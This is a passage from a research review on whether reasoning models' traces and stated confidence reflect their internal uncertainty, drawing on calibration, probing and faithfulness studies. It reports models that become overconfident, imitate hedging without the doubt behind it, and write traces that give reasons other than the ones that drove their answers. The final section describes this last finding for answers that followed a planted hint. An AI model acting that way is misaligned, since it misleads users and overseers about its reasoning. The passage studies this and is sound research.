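Longer traces contain more hedges, so a hedge count may partly measure length. Althoubi tested this on MATH-500. The number of hedges in Qwen3-8B's traces had an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that trace length could explain, AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

In some settings, though, hedging is probably more than a proxy for length. Pandey and colleagues' ratio had a higher AUROC than length in 15 of their 21 combinations. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts after adjusting for the model, the problem and the trace's length. In one of its two sets of tasks, wrong attempts had 0.44 more hedges per thousand characters. In the other, the estimated difference was also positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

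In both sets of tasks, the same analysis found no clear difference in how often the models corrected themselves. This makes sense because a self-correction can mean that the model made a mistake or that it has just fixed one.

Length alone can help identify wrong traces. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. But the two groups overlapped too much for length to show whether a particular trace was right.

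In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) treated a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence. They tested six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten datasets. On a 100-point scale, the average AUROC of length was within two or three points of that of stated confidence. Adding the two gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons on the larger models, so each contains information the other lacks.

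One possible explanation is that hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors. Devic and colleagues checked this on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Among problems with the same rating, length still predicted errors better than chance, although GPT-4o's ratings may not match what is hard for the model being tested.

Length may also become informative because of how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, penalizes wrong responses. It divides the penalty by the response's length, so longer wrong responses are penalized less. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that removes this division. Average AUROC rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with the variant. Length can therefore become informative without the division, though both gains were small.

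They favour a third explanation, based on words such as "maybe" and "alternatively" that tend to appear where the next token has high entropy. Counting the 50 words with the highest entropy worked about as well as measuring length. On TriviaQA, counting "maybe" alone gave an AUROC of 0.814 for one model, compared with 0.810 for length, but they picked "maybe" from the 50 words because it did best on that dataset. The count of all 50 words also correlated with length at more than 0.8, so Althoubi's interpretation is that such counts work because they measure length.

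### Does length depend on reasoning training?

Devic and colleagues found that length was a poor signal before reasoning training and a useful one after it, and concluded that the training changes how length relates to accuracy. Althoubi's results from September 2026 show that length can be a useful signal without reasoning training. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four models that wrote reasoning traces and 0.878 for four that did not. The highest, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training.

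Two of those four non-reasoning models were Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, so they had still received reasoning training. The evidence that length works without this training therefore comes from the two Gemma models.

Althoubi attributes the different results to answer format. On open-ended mathematics, the AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 across the eight models, while on multiple-choice questions it was only 0.521 to 0.798. An open-ended competition problem may need a few lines or several pages, so length can vary more with difficulty. Lucky guesses also lower the AUROC of any signal on multiple-choice questions.

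Format can't be the whole explanation. All of Althoubi's open-ended questions were mathematical and none of the multiple-choice benchmarks was purely mathematical, so the comparison doesn't separate format from subject. TriviaQA isn't multiple choice either, yet for one of Devic and colleagues' models, length did better there than on any other dataset. The two studies are compatible if reasoning training strengthens the signal on questions that otherwise get short, uniform responses, while competition mathematics produces a strong signal with or without that training.

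An operator also can't assume that length will work as well on new questions. Its average AUROC on Althoubi's other four benchmarks was lower than its AUROC on MATH-500, by between 0.079 and 0.220 depending on the model. This was the largest drop of any signal in six of the eight models, and close to the largest in the other two. Part of the drop must come from the change of format, since two of the four benchmarks were multiple choice.

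### Are reasoning models better at stating their confidence?

Three studies addressed different questions about the confidence of reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models are overconfident and that deeper reasoning can make this worse. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports improvement on reasoning tasks but mixed results on factual questions.

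| | Yoon and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Six open models with 32 billion parameters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini | Open models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Baseline | Non-reasoning versions from the same families | No non-reasoning models; two of the four at three levels of effort | Instruction-tuned models from the same families |
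| Questions | Trivia, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | Five sets, from school science to SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Competition mathematics, science, logic puzzles and factual questions |
| Measures | Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC | Average and maximum calibration error | Calibration error, AUROC and related measures |

Yoon and colleagues' result is about improvement over a baseline. On TriviaQA, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The gain doesn't depend on getting more questions right. On a second set of trivia questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version, but its AUROC was 0.721 against 0.643. (The tables give identical figures for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, so one set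 may be a copying error.)

Reasoning models can be better calibrated than non-reasoning models and still be poorly calibrated. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, the reasoning models had Brier scores of 0.275 to 0.385, compared with 0.416 to 0.459 for the non-reasoning models. A model that stated 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25, better than all of them. The reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%, which hurts calibration little on easy trivia but a lot on questions they usually get wrong.

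Mei and colleagues studied this absolute level of overconfidence and found that models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Calibration was good on easy benchmarks and bad on hard ones, with a correlation between accuracy and calibration error of −0.69 for Claude and close to −1 for the other three models. We would expect this from a model whose stated confidence hardly changes. If the stated confidence is always 90%, the calibration error is 0.9 minus the accuracy (as long as accuracy is below 90%), and the correlation is exactly −1. Mei and colleagues didn't measure AUROC, so their results don't show how well the models' confidence ranked answers within a benchmark.

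### When more reasoning helps

The studies also disagree less about longer reasoning than their abstracts suggest. Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. On average, more effort improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, for example, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. The exception was SimpleQA, where accuracy barely rose, calibration error grew, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

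Yoon and colleagues instead stopped traces at eleven points, from the beginning to the natural end, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each. On trivia questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the trace went on, even though their accuracy hardly changed. Non-reasoning models showed no such improvement. Adding the word "Wait" to make the reasoning models continue past the natural end didn't reliably help.

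Reasoning probably improves stated confidence when the model can find evidence for or against its answer. A model that half remembers a well-known fact can recall related facts and test its answer against them. If the fact is obscure, the model may have no related facts to recall, and a longer trace would only elaborate on the original guess.

An experiment by Yoon and colleagues supports this. They removed one feature at a time from the Qwen model's traces on TriviaQA, then asked the model again for its answer and confidence.

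| Trace | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking made both measures worse. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when their prompts included three examples of this kind of reasoning. The frequency of self-corrections may therefore be a poor indicator of whether an answer is right, even though the content of the alternatives helps the model judge the answer.

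Removing the hedges made the model overconfident but improved its ranking of answers, as measured by AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model then stating almost only two confidence levels, 65% and 95%. But merging confidence levels raises AUROC only if the distinctions it removes ranked answers worse than chance. So the hedges may have lowered the model's confidence to a more realistic level overall, but too little for some wrong answers and too much for some right ones.

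Mei and colleagues gave the finished trace to a model in a new session and asked it to find flaws before stating its confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse for Claude.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

Declining to answer is one of the plainest ways to express doubt, but confidence scores leave it out. Zeng and colleagues counted how often models declined to answer on SimpleQA and FreshQA, two sets of factual questions.

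| Model size | Instruction-tuned | Trained on reasoning traces | Further trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

The DeepSeek row compares the instruction-tuned V3 with R1, which is not simply a further-trained version of V3.

Most of the extra answers were wrong. On questions that the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model declined, the version trained on reasoning traces was right only 3.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.717. On questions that all the models of that size answered, it was right 17.5% of the time. The older model had therefore mostly declined questions that its successor would get wrong. DeepSeek-R1 did better, but was right on only 11.4% of the questions that V3 declined.

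This also affects the calibration figures, because Zeng and colleagues calculated them using only the questions each model attempted. On SimpleQA, calibration error at 32 billion parameters was 0.623 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.702 for the one trained on traces, but the second model attempted many more of the difficult questions. On the factual questions that both attempted, the errors were closer, at 0.591 and 0.640 respectively.

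Training helped on reasoning tasks. Calibration error on AIME problems fell from 0.752 for the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model to 0.240 after training on traces and 0.183 after reinforcement learning. AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813 and then 0.928.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer the same reward as an admission of ignorance. A model trained this way has no reason to decline. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that it also depends on the model's stated confidence. Their method, called RLCR, has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

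R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, so the model loses reward for being confident and wrong or unconfident and right.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when q = p. If p is 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6, 0.27 for stating 0.9 and 0.20 for stating 1.

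The reward must also not encourage bad answers that are easy to be certain about. With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn the maximum. With the combined reward, a model whose stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence has this property. Suppose we replace the Brier term with the logarithmic score, which adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that reports 50% confidence in a best answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It would earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus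 for correctness can always outweigh it.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with the average over six other datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
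| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Its confidence ranked answers slightly less well than the ordinary model's answer-token probability did, so the main gain on familiar questions was that confidence matched accuracy more closely. On the other datasets, RLCR ranked answers better than any alternative, but its calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

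The results were less impressive when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics. RLCR cut calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate classifier matched that error and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR also reached an AUROC of 0.78 when the model first learned from 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, but this lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

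The changed reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. On HotpotQA, asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.03 with the analysis and 0.09 without it, and skipping the analysis cut its token use by more than half.

Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. The total shouldn't exceed 1 if only one answer can be right. The RLCR model's total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, which means that at least some of its stated confidence in conflicting answers was too high.

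## Whether written doubt matches internal confidence

Hedges can help to predict errors even if the model writes "maybe" only because it learned from hesitant text. To test whether written doubt matches internal confidence, researchers have to estimate that confidence without relying on the wording and then compare the two.

### Faithful is not the same as calibrated

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure that later work builds on. Let D be the decisiveness of an assertion, meaning the probability that a reader would give it judging only by how the response puts it. Let C be the model's internal confidence in the assertion. The faithfulness score is

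F = 1 − |D − C|

An expressed certainty of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 give a score of 0.7, and swapping the two values gives the same score.

Yona and colleagues estimated a model's confidence in an answer, C, by sampling 20 more answers and taking the share that didn't contradict the first. This estimate doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time without hedging is perfectly faithful, though badly calibrated.

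A model can also be calibrated but unfaithful. Suppose it always says it is 70% sure. On half the questions, its samples all agree, so its internal confidence is 1.0, and it is always right. On the other half, its internal confidence is 0.4 and it is right 40% of the time. It is right 70% of the time overall, so its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it differs from the internal confidence by 0.3 on every question.

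The 2024 study tested five Gemini and GPT models on short factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models wrote no hedges, even when their samples conflicted. When the prompt told them to hedge if unsure, some did, but the hedges were only weakly related to their confidence. The researchers averaged F within each of ten bands of internal confidence, then across the bands. All but two of the 40 results fell between 0.51 and 0.59, and the best was 0.70.

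They compare these results with a baseline of 0.5, the score of a model that is always decisive. But if confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that called every answer "about even" would score 0.75, because 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average. Even the best model scored below that, so a middling score doesn't show that a model's wording follows its confidence at all.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (May 2026), Yona, Geva and Matias proposed faithfulness as a goal for developers. They argue that models' confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for models to avoid errors by declining to answer. In their simulation, a model was wrong 25% of the time and had a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. They would rather have the model give its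 doubtful answers with hedges. They count an error as a hallucination only if it is stated confidently, and they call an error that the model is internally sure of an "honest mistake" that only more knowledge can fix.

They consider this goal feasible because the model has to report only its own state, not the state of the world. "I am confident" would mean only that the model would probably give the same answer again, which holds even if the model repeats the same wrong answer every time. They also warn that training might teach a model only to imitate hedging. For example, it could learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without using its internal confidence.

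### Deliberation after the answer has settled

Reasoning is performative when a trace goes on deliberating although the model has already settled on its answer internally. The term describes a mismatch and doesn't imply an intention to deceive. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues looked for it in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used three methods to predict a model's final answer from the first part of its trace:

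1. An attention probe combines the activations from all the tokens so far, giving some of them more weight, and assigns a probability to each answer option.
2. A forced answer cuts the trace off and makes the model choose an option at once.
3. A text reader, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the same part of the trace and names the option that the model seems to be heading for, or none.

They trained the probe to predict the answer the model would give, right or wrong. The test questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam benchmark, and from the harder GPQA Diamond.

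On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this as the difference in how fast two methods' accuracy rises over the trace, where zero means that both rise at the same rate.

| Model | Questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
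|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its internal answer, but GPT-OSS's did so only partly. The measure is a difference in slopes, so it does not detect a constant gap. It would be zero even if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout.

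Part of the reader's delay comes from its instructions, which told it to name no option rather than guess too early. But both sets of questions used the same instructions, so they don't easily explain why the delay was so much longer on MMLU. A more direct check stopped DeepSeek-R1's traces once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens, so most of the remaining text made little difference to accuracy.

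How easy a question is depends on the model. Averaged over whole MMLU traces, probe accuracy was 55% for a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion, and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. Smaller models apparently have to work out answers that the largest one can recall.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to nine models and seven benchmarks. They converted activations at each step into token probabilities and counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 30%. At 61.9% of steps, this measure agreed with whether the correct answer had appeared in the trace. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the trace continued while the internal signal barely changed.

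Agreement varied more between models than the average suggests. On MMLU-Pro, it was about 0.9 for four models and at most 0.25 for the other five. Qwen2.5 scored 0.90 with 7 billion parameters, 0.19 with 14 billion and 0.90 with 32 billion. Faithfulness is unlikely to vanish at the middle size and then return, so the measure may reflect something else, such as how each model formats its answers. It also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model commits early to a wrong one.

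### Do changes of course reflect real doubt?

The phrase "wait, let me reconsider" is evidence of doubt only if a model writes it less often when it is internally certain. Boppana and colleagues had the text reader mark each step at which a trace backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step, which was true of 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces.

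Traces in which the model was consistently confident had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Written doubt was therefore about twice as frequent when a model was not consistently confident.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. But combined with DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038, the figures imply that about one in seven of its changes of course came from traces in which the probe was confident throughout. A confident trace of 100 steps would still contain two on average. The comparison is also between different questions, so hard questions could simply lower confidence and produce more second thoughts, without any link between a particular doubt and a particular drop in confidence.

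Sometimes written doubt and internal confidence change together. In one trace about the output of a line of Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the trace began to discuss how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

To see whether this was typical, Boppana and colleagues looked for written reconsiderations within ten steps of a 20-percentage-point jump in the probability of the probe's top answer. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a jump as in stretches without one, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA. In some comparisons, GPT-OSS's reconsiderations seemed to come before the jumps, as if writing the doubt had changed the answer. The results varied substantially with the window length and threshold.

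Frequent second thoughts indicate that a model is less settled on a question, but we can't treat an individual "wait" as the moment its confidence changed.

Scalena and colleagues found that models often hedged or rechecked an answer after settling on it, but didn't change it. They located the sentence that raised the model's confidence in its answer most, which they call the commitment boundary. In a typical gpt-oss-20b trace on MATH-500, that sentence raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most important one. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Unlike *Reasoning Theater*, they found that the boundary's position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

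They also corrupted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model kept its answer 61% of the time. When they changed half the numbers instead, these rates fell to 72% and 27%. The model therefore didn't completely ignore the text after the boundary.

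A recheck can be worth doing even if it makes no difference in most traces. Suppose a model finishes a sum, checks it and finds no mistake. In hindsight the check looks performative, because the answer didn't change. But if the same check had found a mistake, the answer would have changed and the boundary would have come later.

### What does a probe detect?

A probe can use any information in the activations that helps predict its label, whether or not the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time on trials where the model had output a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that information about confidence was present even at sites where altering the activations did not change the model's stated confidence.

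A probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training an identical probe on random labels, and it scored at chance. But no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels on new questions, so the control would have given the same result even if the original probe was computing the answers.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) provide better evidence in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They trained a similar probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 MMLU questions that the model got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%. A probe that solved the questions itself should have favoured the correct answers more often.

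Their main concern is that a probe for the final answer could be picking up the next word instead. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name. They tested this on artificial puzzles with several named candidates, placing two probes at the token before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the next name with 96.6% accuracy. The other predicted the final answer with only 22.1% accuracy, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

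With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the result reversed. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its own by 23. Even before the trace had referred to any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above the baseline. So in the setting closest to *Reasoning Theater*, the words about to be written don't explain why the answer can be decoded early. Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed together. They also point out that a readable answer doesn't prove the model has decided, since it might lean towards option B from the start and could still change its answer.

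Interventions test more directly whether a model uses what the probe finds. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took activations from just before the trace and found the direction that separated later "yes" answers from later "no" answers. In all five small Gemma and Qwen models they tested, pushing activations along this direction flipped more answers than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

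But Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token of the response, so their result shows that the direction can influence the answer, not that the model had decided before it began to write. When they repeated the test on a reasoning model, neither kind of push flipped many answers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning models that were deciding whether to call an external tool, where steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark.

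Forced answers avoid part of the problem because the model itself produces the answer. But stopping a model mid-thought puts it in a situation that was rare in its training. On the smaller distilled DeepSeek models, forced answers predicted the final answer much worse than the probes did. The case for early commitment is strongest where both methods agree, as they do for the two large models on MMLU.

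### One trace, three levels of confidence

Probes and forced answers estimate how settled the final answer is. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares wording with confidence at each step of a trace. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive each step was, from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on short hedged answers, but only at 0.63 on longer texts, which are more like reasoning.

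They estimated the internal confidence of each step in three ways:

- DeepConf measures how peaked the next-token probabilities are. It takes the average of −ln p over the five most likely tokens, divides it by 8 and caps the result at 1.
- RCC (Recurrent Confidence Chain) averages the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, using activations to select the ones most closely linked to the previous step. It then combines the result q with the confidence p carried over from earlier steps: p_i = 0.4q_i + 0.6p_{i−1}.
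- Sampling consistency gives the model the question and all the earlier steps, samples ten continuations, and takes the share that a small language model judges consistent with the original step.

Two complete traces for the same question may split the work differently, so they may have no matching steps to compare. Keeping the earlier steps fixed and resampling only what follows gives every continuation the same starting point. To limit computation, Gani and colleagues checked at most 20 steps per trace.

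They applied the measures to seven models on five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law, story-based reasoning and general expert knowledge. A trace's faithfulness is the average of F over its steps. For a whole dataset, they averaged faithfulness by giving equal weight across the range of confidence the model actually used. Here are the averages for the two models they studied most closely.

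| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| Decisiveness | 0.717 | 0.628 |
| Confidence, RCC | 0.730 | 0.813 |
| Confidence, DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.694 |
| Confidence, sampling | 0.682 | 0.760 |
| Faithfulness, RCC | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Faithfulness, DeepConf | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Faithfulness, sampling | 0.660 | 0.674 |

QwQ was more confident than DeepSeek when measured by RCC or sampling, but less confident when measured by DeepConf. DeepSeek was more faithful on two of the three measures, and QwQ on the third. Faithfulness also had little to do with accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek's decisiveness (0.68) was close to its estimated confidence (0.65 to 0.73), even though it got 6.3% of the answers right.

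The fixed-hedge problem is worse here because the average covers only the range of confidence that the model uses. If a model's confidence stays between 0.6 and 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 scores about 0.9, which is higher than the actual scores of 0.66 to 0.78. Correlations are more informative. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling consistency. Across steps, the correlations were 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with sampling.

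The effect of training was clearest in a comparison of two ordinary models with versions of them that other researchers had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The table uses RCC for confidence and faithfulness.

| Model and questions | Decisiveness, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Faithfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.69 |
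| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80, 0.46 | 0.84, 0.89 | 0.82, 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.97, 0.75 | 0.94, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96, 0.58 | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.88, 0.64 |

The tuned models sounded much less sure, but their estimated confidence barely changed. We would expect this if they had copied the hesitant style of the traces without the uncertainty behind it, as Yona, Geva and Matias feared. The result doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence, because that finding was about how well a final stated number matches accuracy.

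Prompts didn't improve faithfulness either. One described the models as precisely aware of their own uncertainty and listed hedges with matching probabilities. With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 62.8% to 77.2%, but its faithfulness under RCC fell from 0.788 to 0.780.

### Is there one true level of uncertainty?

The estimates can differ widely even on a single trace. QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier decision. The trace wavered before concluding, correctly, that the sentence did not, and its average decisiveness was 0.565.

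| Estimator | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.880 | 0.615 |

The faithfulness scores are lower than you would expect from the average confidence because gaps in opposite directions at different steps don't cancel out. The same wording appears to match internal confidence fairly well on one measure but greatly understate it on another.

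Some of the disagreement comes from scale. If one token has a probability of 99.6% and the four next most likely tokens have 0.1% each, DeepConf gives a confidence of 0.69 after dividing by 8. Dividing by 6 would give 0.92. Gani and colleagues chose 8 to fit the range of values in their early tests, so the gap between D and this C has no natural meaning. RCC's smoothing also hides sudden doubt, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in the current step lowers the running confidence only to 0.74.

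Rescaling can't explain the different correlations, however, because rank correlations don't depend on scale. The estimators respond to different things. In a story question about where a pilot would look for a logbook, QwQ wrote a three-step trace and got the answer wrong, with a sampling confidence of 1. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps and got it right, with a sampling confidence of 0.535. Sampling confidence can be high for a short, wrong line of thought because it is easy to reproduce, and lower for a careful one because there are many places to continue differently.

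Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single uncertainty signal independent of the estimator. Disagreement between estimators doesn't prove this, since inaccurate estimators of a single signal can also disagree. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers a middle position. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted both the model's stated confidence and a separate, calibrated confidence score. Each measure contained information that the other lacked, but neither added much information beyond the activations. Both could therefore reflect parts of one richer internal state. However, a whole set of activations is a far more flexible predictor than a single number, so it would probably predict better even if it contained several unrelated signals.

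Confidence readings from a model's activations also depend on which layer researchers probe. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes were usually best calibrated around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers. Saying that a model "is 70% sure" is therefore incomplete unless we also say what it is sure of and how we measured its confidence.

The three step-level estimators can misjudge written doubt because they don't directly measure confidence in the final answer. Suppose a model is undecided between options B and C and writes "I'm not sure whether it's B or C". If all ten continuations express the same doubt, sampling consistency is 1. A decisiveness of 0.2 then gives a faithfulness of 0.2, even though the sentence accurately describes the model's state. This may explain some of the apparent timidity in the results, where confidence as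 measured by RCC exceeded decisiveness in 65% of cases. A fairer test of that sentence would let the model finish its reasoning many times from that point, as Bigelow and colleagues did to find forks, and check whether the answers split between B and C.

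## Whether a trace explains its answer

A trace can convey a model's confidence accurately and still misstate why the model chose its answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure of option C, writes that it is fairly confident, and gives a chemical argument for C. Suppose also that the prompt mentions a professor who favours C, and that the model would have chosen B without that mention. The wording then matches the model's confidence, but the chemistry doesn't explain its choice. In this section, faithfulness means a match between the reasons in a trace and the process that produced the answer, rather than between wording and confidence as in the previous section.

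Faithfulness is different from correctness and from plausibility, which is how convincing the reasons are to a reader. A trace containing a misremembered formula is still faithful if the model used that formula to reach its wrong answer. If the model instead recalls the right answer and then makes up a derivation, the trace is unfaithful, however convincing the derivation is.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label the faithfulness of 1,183 traces from four models. The experts judged 23% of the traces with right answers unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers. Faithfulness was therefore correlated with correctness, but 185 right answers had unfaithful traces and 189 wrong answers had faithful ones. Nobody can observe the underlying process directly, so the experts looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations.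 This means they were partly grading the quality of the argument, and could have judged a fluent but invented explanation faithful.

Faithfulness matters when paths conflict because the remedy depends on why they conflict. Suppose half of a model's paths answer yes to a forecasting question and half answer no, and the traces differ over whether "by 2035" includes that year. Rewording the date will resolve the conflict if that ambiguity caused it, but not if the answers depend on the order of the options, as some did in Ding's test. Arcuschin and colleagues also reported contradictory answers to linked questions, with plausible traces on both sides.

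### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a trace is faithful by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, with prompts that, for example, attributed an answer to an authority. Models followed these hints without mentioning them.

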